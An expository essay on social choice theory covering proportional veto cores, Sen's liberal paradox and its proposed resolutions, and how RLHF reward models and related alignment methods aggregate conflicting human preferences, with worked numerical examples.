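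Unequal weights can also be deliberate. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, describes a range of rules that runs from majority power to minority protection. At one end, an option's weight is its share of first-place votes. In the original river example, this gives P a weight of two thirds and T a weight of one third. C can't block P because the options C prefers to it have too little weight. A and B can block everything else, so the group picks P. At the other end, all options have equal weight, and the group picks R. If we mix the two, the group picks P until the equal weights make up five sevenths of the mixture, and R beyond that.

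Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, measure how much protecting minorities can hurt the group as a whole. They treat voters and options as points in a space and add up the distances from all voters to each option. A rule that uses only rankings can't always find the option with the lowest total distance, and without randomizing, it can't guarantee a total below three times the lowest possible. Weighting options by first-place votes guarantees a total of at most three times the lowest. With equal weights and m options, the total can be up to 2m − 1 times the lowest, or nine times with five options.

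They also study rules in between, which weight an option by how many voters place it among their top k. Under these rules, a coalition with more than 1/k of the voters can always block an option that all its members rank last. With five options and k = 2, the coalition needs more than half the voters, and the total cost is at most five times the lowest possible. With k = 5, it needs more than a fifth, and the limit on total cost rises to nine times the lowest possible.

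These are worst cases. In 500 simulated elections with voters in four separate clusters, Rossi found that moving towards equal weights favoured options near the centre, which had lower total costs on average. Minority protection in this sense also differs from maximin. Kizilkaya and Kempe show that the worst-off voter's cost can be up to three times the lowest possible at every value of k, so giving minorities more blocking power doesn't improve that guarantee.

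Weighting by first-place votes can also leave in the core an option that every voter ranks below another. Suppose one voter ranks four options a, b, c, d and another ranks them d, b, c, a. Neither b nor c is anyone's first choice, so both have a weight of zero. The core then includes c, although both voters prefer b. Rossi fixes this by adding the same small weight to every option, which lets the two voters block c together. If the added weight is small enough for the number of voters and options, the total cost is still at most three times the lowest possible.

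### When the question is consent

A group may want to know which options to permit, rather than which one to choose. Examples include the answers an AI system may give and the treatments doctors may offer. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study this question. In their model, each voter ranks the options and also says which ones she accepts. Society can permit all of them, none, or any number in between. They give three reasons for withholding consent from an option:

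- too few people accept it;
- it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority;
- a clearly better option is available.

The proportional veto core was designed for the second reason and can give strange results when applied to the wider question. Suppose ten voters consider eleven options. Each voter ranks a different option last and option d second to last, and accepts the other nine. Every voter blocks her last choice, so the core contains only d, which nobody accepts, even though nine of the ten voters accept each of the other options.

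The core also lets people block options they accept. Suppose each river town accepts anything worth at least 45 to it. A and B both accept Q, but they block it because they prefer P and R. This makes sense if the group needs a single winner, but not if it is deciding what to tolerate. Dong and colleagues therefore allow only voters who reject an option to help block it. The river group then permits both Q and R. The change doesn't remove d from the example with eleven options, because it only makes blocking harder.

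Their approval-weighted veto core deals with d by comparing a coalition with the people who accept the option, rather than with the whole group. If a voters accept x, then k voters who reject it can block it if they all prefer a share q of the options to x and

k/a + q > 1.

The rule also excludes anything that nobody accepts, because if fewer than half the voters accept an option, the rest can always block it. In a group of 100, ten people can be sure of blocking about 11% of the options, close to their proportional share, and 40 people can be sure of blocking 67%. Dong and colleagues also considered doubling every coalition's power, which would have the same effect on unpopular options but would let ten people block 20% of the options.

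The new rule gives coalitions more power than Moulin's limit allows, so it sometimes permits nothing. This happens in the eleven-option example, where each of the ten popular options has one opponent who can block it. Dong and colleagues regard an empty result as legitimate, and it can be a sensible answer to a question about consent. They add that a group willing to protect minorities less could reasonably permit all ten popular options. A group that has to act would need some way to choose an option when the rule permits none.

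For the third reason, they add a filter based on pairwise majority votes that take acceptance into account. If some options are acceptable to everyone, the filter removes all the others. In the river example with a threshold of 45, it removes R and leaves Q, the same result as the satisficing rule.

Dong and colleagues compared these rules on five datasets: 319 cases where people judged four AI answers to an ethical question, nine political surveys, 60 cases about priority for kidney transplants, choices about how self-driving cars should behave, and synthetic elections. The veto core based only on rejections permitted an option with less than majority support in 52 of the AI cases and in all of the political, kidney and car cases. A simple majority threshold permitted an option that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of the AI cases and 37 of the kidney cases. The approval-weighted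 rule did neither in any of the five datasets.

That success follows from the rule's definition, so the data mainly show how often the simpler rules fail. The evidence is also less direct in the kidney cases, where Dong and colleagues inferred acceptance from the weights people gave to patients' characteristics. Without the final filter, the approval-weighted rule often permitted options that some people rejected, even when another option was acceptable to everyone. Each of the rules without the filter did this in at least 132 of the 175 AI cases where some answer was acceptable to everyone.

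### One person against a large group

Proportional vetoes protect people according to how many of them object. In a group of 1,000 with five options, more than 200 people must share a last choice before they can be sure of blocking it. A lone person can block something only if there are more options than people. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev with four voters and five options, the fourth voter alone keeps option b out of the core. When a fifth voter joins, nobody can block anything alone, and b enters the core even though the new voter also ranks it next to last.

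The size of the harm doesn't affect C's blocking power, because C's ranking would be the same if P destroyed it instead of costing it 30 points. In the river example, C can block P only because it counts as one of three parties. If the parties are instead the residents of the three towns, and everyone votes with their town, C's residents can block P only if they make up more than a fifth of the population. If they make up a tenth, A's and B's residents can together block every option except P, including R. Whether the rule protects C therefore depends on who the group decides to count as a party.

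Full vetoes would paralyse a group of 1,000, so they need some limit, but the limit doesn't have to depend on numbers alone. The group could give more blocking power to people with more at stake, since Kizilkaya and Kempe's version of the core allows unequal weights for voters as well as options. It would then have to judge whose stakes are higher, an interpersonal comparison it can avoid by using rankings. It could also keep proportional vetoes for most decisions and give each person a full veto over a short list of matters, such as what happens to their own body.

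## Sen's liberal paradox: when personal vetoes defeat a shared preference

When two people each have a full veto over a few private matters, their vetoes can conflict with a preference that everyone shares. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) gives two examples of such matters: the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Sen thought society should let you decide these even if a majority disagrees with you. He then proved that a group can't always honour such rights and also follow its unanimous preferences.

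### The theorem

A person is decisive over two options if, whenever the one they prefer is available, the group must reject the other. Sen set three conditions for a method of group choice.

1. Unrestricted preferences: the method works whatever rankings the members have.
2. The Pareto principle, in its weak version: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group does not choose y when x is available.
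3. Minimal liberty: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options.

No method that always selects something satisfies all three.

Geist (2009), in a talk also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, points out that Sen required less consistency than Arrow did, only that every finite list of options have a best one. Sen also didn't require the group to decide between two options using only the members' rankings of those two. Comparing utilities between people can avoid Arrow's result but can't, by itself, avoid Sen's, because Sen's proof holds whatever else the group knows about its members.

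### One copy of a book

Sen's example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the subject of a 1960 obscenity trial. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let it go unread, which he thinks a waste. The utilities below fit these rankings, though the proof uses only the order.

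| Option | Prude | Lewd | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Prude reads | 6 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Lewd reads | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book or leaves it unread.

1. Prude prefers nobody reading to reading it himself, so his right rules out "Prude reads".
2. Lewd prefers reading it himself to nobody reading, so his right rules out "nobody reads".
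3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle rules out "Lewd reads".

No option remains. Written as a ranking, Lewd reading beats nobody reading, which beats Prude reading, which beats Lewd reading.

The two rights in this example have one option in common, "nobody reads". A general proof must also cover rights over the same pair and rights with no option in common. If both people are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it. If one is decisive over x and y and the other over z and w, suppose the first ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. Then x beats y by the first person's right, y beats z because both prefer it, z beats w by the second person's right, and w beats x because both prefer it.

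A group can avoid the impossibility by applying the conditions only when exactly two options are available. Its pairwise choices can then form a cycle, and it can choose any of the three options when all are available. But Prude's right would no longer protect him in that three-way choice, and Geist shows that the impossibility returns once the conditions cover such choices.

The conflict is between two ideas that are both called "unanimity", one person's veto and a preference that everyone shares. They don't conflict under the unanimity rule, because a veto only keeps the status quo and nobody vetoes a change that everyone prefers. If nobody is reading at the start, Prude can block both alternatives, including Lewd's reading in private. Sen's rights cover fewer matters but are stronger, because Lewd can use his to bring about a change that Prude opposes.

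The utilitarian sum picks "Prude reads", against Prude's wish to leave the book alone. If nobody reading were worth 20 to Prude instead of 10, the sum would pick that outcome and override Lewd's right. The sum can never satisfy both rights here, because "Lewd reads" always has a lower total than "Prude reads". Maximin also picks "Prude reads", as the table shows.

Two early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, replied that liberalism protects a choice only when it doesn't affect anyone else's welfare. In an answer also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1971) called this version of liberalism an "empty box". A freedom that lapses as soon as anybody objects protects nothing that the Pareto principle doesn't already protect. Someone who wants to read an unpopular book or wear an unpopular dress needs the right because others object.

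### Waiving a right

In 1974 Allan Gibbard proposed keeping the Pareto principle and limiting rights that conflict with it. Under his rule, a person loses the right to x over y if insisting on x would let the others, through their own rights and shared preferences, move the group to something that person likes no better than y. If Prude insists that nobody read the book, Lewd can use his right to read it, which Prude likes less than reading it himself, so Prude's right lapses. Lewd keeps his right because nobody reading is already his worst outcome, and the group picks "Prude reads".

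This outcome also has the highest total, but Gibbard's rights can still block the option with the highest total in other cases. Suppose Lewd can't read, so the only options are "Prude reads" and "nobody reads". Prude loses nothing by insisting on his right not to read, so the right stands and nobody reads, even though "Prude reads" has the higher total, 16 against 10.

Sen objected that Gibbard gives up the right whenever it conflicts with a shared preference. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality — Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, found two further problems, using Gibbard's example of a marriage. Edwin most wants to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina wants to marry Edwin and would rather stay single than marry the judge, who is willing to marry her. Edwin has a right to stay single, and Angelina has a right to marry the judge. If both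 are honest about their preferences, Edwin stays single. If Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin's insistence on staying single seems to lead to her marrying the judge, the outcome he likes least, so his right lapses and he has to marry her.

The other problem arises even if Angelina really prefers the judge to staying single. Edwin then has to marry her while the judge is available, but can stay single if the judge leaves town. His right therefore depends on an option that the group doesn't choose. Karni doubts that such an outcome is just if threats, counter-threats and cheating can produce it.

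Rights can also be limited by a maximin test rather than by a shared preference. In a 1978 article reprinted in his collected papers, *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), Suzumura used such a test to make rights consistent with the Pareto principle. With the utilities in the table, the test would presumably stop Prude from insisting that nobody read, because that leaves Lewd at 0 when another option leaves both men with at least 6. Applying the test requires comparing people's utility levels, which a right normally lets them avoid.

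### Trading rights by contract

If both men prefer that Prude read the book, they could agree that he will. Gibbard appealed to the libertarian tradition of free contract, in which people may use their rights or bargain them away. Forbidding the deal would override a preference both men share.

The agreement is hard to keep. Once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, which is the worst result for Lewd. If Lewd expects this, he won't hand it over. Someone could enforce the contract by watching Prude read, but having the state police private reading would defeat much of the purpose of the right. Sen also thought that the two men might never seek such a contract if they place some value on minding their own business. He accepted that people may trade rights of this kind, but argued that being allowed to trade doesn't guarantee that they will.

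Harel and Nitzan proposed exchanging the rights themselves. Prude would decide whether Lewd reads, and Lewd would decide whether Prude reads. Prude would then choose nobody reading over Lewd reading, and Lewd would choose Prude reading over nobody reading, so the group would settle on "Prude reads". Suzumura objects that letting one man use his own tastes to decide what another reads is paternalism. He also constructs a case in which such exchanges turn a consistent set of rights into an inconsistent one.

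A sale is easier to enforce because Prude wants to do what the deal requires. In an essay for Econlib, the economist Pedro Schwartz supposes that Lewd owns the only copy and sells it to Prude, who locks it away. If money can transfer utility point for point, a price of 8 leaves Prude with 2 and Lewd with 8, compared with 0 and 6 if Lewd reads. But the sale works by adding an option that includes a payment. It also depends on there being only one copy, since Lewd could otherwise buy another.

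Trade appeals to a group that adds up utilities because it can raise the total without anyone else having to measure it, since the parties' agreement shows that each expects to gain. When they can't write or enforce the contract, a utilitarian may be tempted to impose its result, which would make Prude read a book he never agreed to read.

### Rights as limits on the options

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick answered Sen by giving rights priority. He argued that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, before the group chooses anything. If someone has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, the group should not rank the outcomes in which that person lives in New York. It may use a social ranking for whatever remains, "if there are any choices left to make".

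In the book example, Prude declines to read and Lewd reads, which leaves nothing more to choose. Both men would have preferred the reverse, so Nozick accepts that the Pareto principle is violated. On his view, a group may maximize the sum only among options compatible with everyone's exercise of their rights, so the sum is 6 although 16 was possible. Maximizing the sum among options that nobody vetoes is restricted in the same way, except that Nozick's limits cover each person's own affairs rather than everything they dislike.

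Someone still has to decide which affairs are a person's own. That is easy in Nozick's example of choosing where to live, but much harder for the factory smoke in Rae's argument.

### Preferences that should not count

Sen himself gave up unrestricted use of the Pareto principle. Both men prefer that Prude read the book rather than Lewd, but for unappealing reasons. Prude wants to keep the book from Lewd, and Lewd wants to watch Prude suffer. In 1976 Sen suggested that some parts of a person's ranking should not count, perhaps with that person's consent.

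Suzumura restates the proposal precisely. The group forms a ranking that respects everyone's preferences about their own private matters. Here it puts Lewd reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above Prude reading. A person is liberal if she asks the group to count only those of her preferences that agree with such a ranking. If Lewd is liberal, he withdraws his preference for Prude reading over Lewd reading. The group then has no unanimous preference against Lewd reading, so it can choose that option. Prude could withdraw the same preference instead, with the same result. One liberal is always enough to remove the conflict if the rights are consistent with one another, and nobody has to give up a preference about their own affairs.

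Geist objects that Prude may dread what Lewd will do after reading a book Prude considers dangerous, which is a concern about other people's safety rather than nosiness. The group can't tell his motive from his ranking. If it asks why people have their preferences, its rule no longer works from preferences alone.

The same filter can apply to the sum. Suppose we count only the effect of each man's own reading on him. Prude then gets 6 if he reads and 10 if he doesn't, while Lewd gets 6 if he reads and 0 if he doesn't. "Lewd reads" now has the highest total, 16, against 10 for nobody reading and 6 for Prude reading. The filtered sum respects every purely private choice, because such a choice affects only one person's counted utility. But the filter would also exclude a neighbour's complaint about smoke if someone wrongly classed it as meddling.

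### Rights as permitted moves in a game

Other critics thought Sen had described rights incorrectly. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) developed this criticism in *Individual Rights Revisited* with an example about shirts. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first likes to match the second, and the second likes to differ. Here are their rankings, with the first person's shirt named first.

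| Rank | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | white, white | blue, white |
| 2 | blue, blue | white, blue |
| 3 | blue, white | white, white |
| 4 | white, blue | blue, blue |

Suppose two people each choose between the same two shirts, and the first wants to match while the second wants to differ. If each person is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in their own shirt, the group can't choose any outcome. The second person can reject any outcome where the shirts match, and the first can reject any where they differ. Gibbard discovered this conflict, which arises from rights alone, without the Pareto principle.

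Suppose each person picks a shirt without knowing what the other will wear, and each avoids their worst possible result. The first wears blue, because white risks the outcome they rank last, and the second wears white for the same reason. Given the second person's choice, the first would rather be in white too. By Sen's definition the group has violated the first person's right, yet both people chose freely. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura conclude that a person's right over shirts is only a right to choose their own. Sen's definition, extended to every pair of outcomes that differ only in the first person's shirt, would let that person guarantee a match.

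Game-form accounts of rights list the players, the moves each may make, and the outcome of every combination of moves. A right consists of the freedom to make any permitted move, together with other people's duty not to interfere or make forbidden moves. For example, a guest may accept or decline an invitation but may not force someone to invite them at gunpoint. This approach also covers rights that don't depend on preferences. A state that executes a man for his religion violates his rights even if he wants to be a martyr.

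However, a better description of rights doesn't remove Sen's conflict. Suppose Prude and Lewd each own a copy of the book, and each is free to read it or not. We can keep the earlier utilities by assuming that Prude starts at 10, loses 4 if he reads and loses 10 if Lewd reads. Lewd gains 6 if he reads and 10 if Prude reads. The first number in each cell is Prude's utility.

| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
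|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | −4, 16 | 6, 10 |
| Prude doesn't read | 0, 6 | 10, 0 |

Prude is better off not reading whatever Lewd does, and Lewd is better off reading whatever Prude does. They end up with 0 and 6, although both would prefer the 6 and 10 they would get by each doing the opposite. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that is worse for both. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura expected the conflict to persist under almost any plausible account of rights. Suzumura and Yoshihara report in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (2006) that Pattanaik (1996) and Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997) proved several versions of the paradox for game forms.

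Sen's reply concerned which moves a game should permit. "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'," he wrote in 1992. Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate the problem with a smoker and a non-smoker in a railway compartment. If the company lets passengers smoke freely, the smoker does so and the non-smoker leaves. If smoking requires the other passenger's permission, the non-smoker refuses and both stay. The company has to choose between these two sets of rules, each of which gives somebody a right.

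A utilitarian could make that choice by comparing total utility. If smoking is worth 5 to the smoker and leaving lowers the other passenger's utility by 3, free smoking produces the higher total. If leaving lowers it by 8, the permission rule does. A utilitarian company could set the rule according to what usually happens and then leave each pair of passengers alone, even when an exception would raise the total. Passengers would have more security than if the company recalculated for every journey, but their right would still depend on total utility, and they would lose it if the usual losses changed.

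### One AI system for all its users

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare an AI system's outputs, developers fit a reward model to their judgments, and the system learns to produce outputs that the model scores highly. Mishra treats the outputs as the options and the people who compare them as the voters. He concludes that no democratic version of the method can respect every user's private ethical preferences, and therefore that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

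Mishra's example has three outputs about a political party. Output 1 calls it fascist, output 2 denies that it is fascist, and output 3 calls its agenda complicated. Person A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and person B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets B decide between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3. That puts 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, which is consistent and satisfies the Pareto principle, because both people prefer 3 to 1. The example therefore doesn't show a contradiction. A contradiction does arise if A decides between 1 and 2 while B decides between 2 and 3. A's right then puts 1 above 2, B's puts 2 above 3, and their shared preference puts 3 above 1.

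The slip doesn't affect the theorem, which holds for outputs as well as books. But the repaired example assumes that the choice between 1 and 2 is A's private business, and it's hard to see why it should be when A and B receive the same output. Sen's rights are plausible when two options differ only in one person's own affairs. If a system must treat all its users alike, almost any change in its behaviour affects all of them, so few pairs of outputs meet this condition. The theorem then rarely applies, and the users have an ordinary disagreement about a shared system.

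The theorem also doesn't support Mishra's claim that any system trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen proved that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict, not that all do. If Prude didn't care what Lewd read, they would have no conflict. Developers could also honour all the private preferences by sometimes giving up the Pareto principle, as long as those preferences are consistent with one another.

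Mishra recommends "narrow" alignment, with separate systems for particular tasks or groups of users. This probably helps when members of a group want similar things, but two members with private rights and certain combinations of preferences are still enough to produce the paradox.

### Letting each user decide

Developers can go further and let the system behave differently for each user. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for this, within safety limits that apply to everyone. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, she writes, a model trained on their averaged preferences will favour directness and suit only the 60%, whereas a model that adapts to each user could suit everyone. She calls personalization a Pareto improvement because users in the minority gain and those in the majority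 lose nothing.

An option is now a list of settings, one for each user. If each person's utility depends only on their own setting, giving everyone their favourite maximises each person's utility. The sum, maximin and the Pareto principle all support this, and nobody's right conflicts with these rules or with anyone else's right. Mishra's result doesn't apply because it assumes that people can have any preferences over the options, whereas here they have none about other people's settings.

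People can care about one another's settings without causing the paradox. Suppose everyone has a favourite setting for their own assistant, whatever the others choose, and would never give it up to change somebody else's. Once everyone has their favourite, any change takes it away from at least one person, who will object, so no alternative is unanimously preferred. The paradox returns only when people care more about others' assistants than about their own, as Prude and Lewd do about reading. A developer could reasonably ignore most preferences of that kind, for the reasons Sen gave.

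Preferences about real effects on others are different from meddlesome ones. Imagine ten patients whose assistants can flood a clinic with booking requests. Each patient who uses this tactic gains 3 and causes a loss of 1 to each of the other nine. Whatever the others do, each does better by using it. If all ten use it, each ends up with 3 − 9 = −6, compared with 0 if nobody does. All ten would prefer a ban, but a right to configure one's own assistant leads them to the worse result. Their shared preference for a ban isn't meddlesome, so discounting it would be a mistake.

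A contract works better here than it did for the book, because the developer can enforce it by disabling the tactic in every copy. The ban also gives the higher sum, since each use gains one patient 3 and loses the others 9 in total. If the other patients each lost only 0.2, or 1.8 in all, allowing the tactic would give the higher sum. Some systems, such as a household robot or an assistant that speaks to a whole classroom, can't have separate settings for each user, so their users must again share one behaviour.

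Gârbacea wants safety limits around personal settings. Users have to share those limits, and somebody has to choose them. The most cautious user sets the limits for everyone if each user can veto new permissions, and the least cautious user does if each can veto new restrictions.

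## How trained AI systems combine conflicting judgments

People who share an AI system have to combine their judgments about its behaviour, including its safety limits, somehow. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers combine these judgments when they fit the reward model, although they usually treat that step as measurement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which voting rule the fitting applies.

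### From comparisons to scores

Developers pool the choices of the people who compare the answers, called annotators, as if these people were interchangeable. They then look for a score r for each answer that best predicts the choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a random annotator prefers x to y is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that 73% will choose x. When developers train the language model on these scores, they penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

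Scores fitted to annotators' comparisons recover what the annotators want if they all want the same thing and differ only because of occasional slips, but are a compromise if they really disagree. Suppose we know how the whole population divides on every pair of answers to one prompt, and each answer can have any score. The best-fitting model predicts each answer's average win rate against the others correctly, because otherwise raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. Answers with higher average win rates therefore get higher scores. This produces the same ranking as the Borda count, which gives an answer one point for each answer that a voter ranks below it.

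Suppose A, B and C compare the five river options and always choose the one with the higher utility. P beats each of the others two to one, so its average win rate is two thirds. R loses to P, beats Q and T two to one and beats S unanimously, so its average is also two thirds. The reward model therefore gives P and R the same score. The utilitarian sum ranks P first, while a veto for C would exclude P. If P were worth −1,000 to C instead of 10, its total would fall from 210 to −800, but the reward model's scores would not change.

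Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. It tends to rank polarizing answers lower, and its critics say it rewards blandness. Developers often simplify the data first by replacing each split vote with the majority's choice. The fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise contests an option wins. P wins all four of its contests and R wins three, so this breaks the tie and gives C's objection even less weight.

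Like the proportional veto core, the scores depend on which answers are on the list. If we add a near-copy of P that is slightly worse for everyone, P moves ahead of R, while adding such a copy of R puts R ahead instead. This can easily happen because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives answers less weight when they have many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

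Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because they have to generalize to answers that nobody has compared. This can make them violate even a unanimous preference. Suppose a model scores answers only by their length, and everyone ranks a 110-word answer first, a 10-word answer second and a 20-word answer last. The best fit gives longer answers higher scores, because the longest answer wins both of its comparisons. The model then scores the 20-word answer above the 10-word one, although everyone prefers the shorter one. Real models use far more features, but Halpern and colleagues report proofs that richer classes of reward model can fail in the same way.

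### A strong objection that barely registers

The Bradley–Terry model does partly account for strength of preference, since it assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more. But consistency can't exceed 100%. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which this limit hides a serious objection.

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer X to answer Y by one unit of utility, while the other 30% prefer Y by M units. The first group chooses X 73% of the time. If M is 3, the second group chooses X about 5% of the time, and X wins 52.6% of all comparisons. If M is 100, the second group practically never chooses X, but X still wins 51.2%. Choosing X over Y changes average utility by −0.2 in the first case and −29.3 in the second, but a reward model trained on these comparisons prefers X in both.

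Fitting the same data better wouldn't help, because a population in which everyone very slightly prefers X would also produce a 51.2% split, and in that population X would be the better choice on average. Halpern and colleagues describe how much total utility can be lost when the data don't show how strongly people prefer each answer. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and let η measure how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each annotator makes one comparison and η is large, any rule can end up with a total about η/2 times smaller than the best possible. For the Borda winner, this factor is at least about η in the worst case.

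Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower figure. It trains the system to do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons against any rival system, which may mean choosing at random among several answers. In the river example, P beats every other option, so the system always picks P, and the better guarantee for the total does not help C.

Collecting more information from each annotator can help. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the kinds of people in the population. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

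Even then, developers infer how much people care from how consistently they choose. Someone who always makes the same choice about comma placement therefore counts as caring more than someone whose choices about medical advice vary. A utilitarian sum requires comparing how strongly different people care, and developers make that comparison implicitly when they assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

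### Estimating average utility

Aouad and colleagues want the reward model to rank answers by average utility. Ordinary fitting can fail to do this even when strong preferences are evenly balanced, because it gives the most weight to people who are nearly undecided, and a person's weight shrinks towards zero as their preferences become stronger.

Ordinary fitting matches the size of the split on each pair of answers as closely as possible, while the Sign Estimator maximises the number of individual choices its ranking agrees with, which means ranking the majority's choice higher in each pair where possible. This recovers the ranking by average utility if preferences vary symmetrically around the average. For example, suppose one person prefers X by 3 and another prefers Y by 1. The average is 1 in favour of X, and each person is 2 away from it. They choose X 95% and 27% of the time respectively,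 so X wins 61% of the comparisons and the majority choice agrees with the average.

The 70%/30% example isn't symmetric. X wins most of its comparisons, so the Sign Estimator also ranks X higher despite the strong objection. The method corrects a bias against people with strong preferences only when those people are split roughly evenly between the two sides.

Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people. For each one, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's survey answers and asked how likely that person would be to prefer one chatbot answer to another. They repeated this for 43,834 pairs of answers, so they could calculate average utility and compare the estimates with it. Ordinary fitting ranked about 12% of pairs differently from average utility, and the Sign Estimator about 8%. The angle between the estimated and true preferences, which would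 be 0° for a perfect estimate, was 63° with ordinary fitting and 41° with the Sign Estimator.

This population did not satisfy the symmetry condition exactly, so the method can tolerate some violation of it. But the simulated people were fairly alike: their probabilities of preferring a given answer differed by ten percentage points on average. When Aouad and colleagues artificially enlarged the differences, the method's advantage over ordinary fitting grew. Neither test shows how the method would handle a small group of real people with a grave objection.

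### Raising the lowest group's reward

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a maximin alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. They divide annotators into groups by alternately assigning each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices and refitting each group's reward model to its members' choices. They then train the language model to maximize the lowest expected reward of any group, regardless of group size. They reported that win rates rose by more than 16% on average compared with ordinary training, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without harming the majority.

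These results depend on finding the right groups. Aouad and colleagues tested the grouping step as a way of estimating average utility. Dividing the simulated people into two groups gave better estimates than ordinary fitting, but three or five groups did worse than two, possibly because each group then had less data. The Sign Estimator did better than any of them. They didn't test the maximin objective itself, but a system can't protect the worst-off group if the grouping step has mixed its members with others.

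Maximin also requires comparing the groups' levels of reward, but pairwise choices show only differences between rewards. Adding the same amount to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged but can change which group counts as worst-off, as it did with C's utilities in the river example. Developers therefore have to choose a common zero point, such as each group's reward from the model before training, and justify that choice separately.

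### Thresholds on secondary scores

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of satisficing to several reward models at once. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. It works while the language model generates text, so users could change the thresholds without retraining the model.

At each step, SITAlign takes ten candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word). For each candidate, it estimates the scores the finished answer would get. It then favours candidates with a high weighted total, giving extra weight to any criterion that would otherwise miss its threshold.

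In one test, harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so the test used −12 as the threshold. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, but the weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness. SITAlign gave up some harmlessness above the threshold to gain helpfulness. That exchange is good only if the threshold is high enough, and up to a tenth of the answers scoring above −12 could still be harmful.

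The thresholds apply to expected scores, so an individual answer can fall below them. The mathematical analysis assumes that some way of writing answers clears every threshold with room to spare, and the paper gives no fallback if none does. The shortcut SITAlign uses to calculate the weights would normally still return finite numbers, so the system would probably write an answer that missed a threshold and give no warning. A developer who wanted a refusal or a human decision then would have to add a check.

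SITAlign also sets thresholds for qualities of an answer, such as harmlessness, rather than for groups of people. The harmlessness score may come from pooled comparisons, which can erase a minority's idea of harm before the threshold applies. To guarantee each group an acceptable answer, developers would need a separate score and threshold for each group. They would then have to decide what to do when no answer meets every threshold, a problem SITAlign leaves unresolved.

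### Influence in proportion to numbers

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a system trained hard on either ordinary reward scores or Nash learning will always give the majority's answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose giving each answer with a probability that reflects how many people rank it first.

Pairwise choices don't reveal exactly what share of people rank each option first, but they do set an upper limit. Anyone who ranks an option first prefers it in every comparison, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues make each option's probability of being chosen proportional to that lowest win rate.

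| Option | Average win rate | Lowest win rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 67% | 67% | 40% |
| R | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| Q | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| T | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| S | 17% | 0% | 0% |

P is the first choice of two towns and T of one, so each plan gets 60% of its proportional share, and the rest goes to the compromises R and Q. C's expected utility is about 35, compared with 10 if the group always picks P and 40 under the status quo. This method may be reasonable for many small decisions, such as which films to recommend, but if the towns are making one permanent decision, C faces a 40% chance of P, the plan it would veto.

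Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. It gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while ordinary training and Nash learning gave some people's favourites no share. But its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for ordinary training. Kim and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable, because no rule can always pick an option that beats all the others and also give every first choice some share.

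The results were weaker for language models. When a small model had to choose among ten colours for 1,000 simulated people, the least well-represented colour got about 9% of its proportional share, compared with practically nothing under a standard training method. In a test with groups that preferred different writing styles, the least well-represented style got 50% of its share, compared with 38% under the standard method. Pairwise data also limit what any method can guarantee when there are many options. With ten options, no method can guarantee every first choice more than a fifth of its proportional share in all populations.

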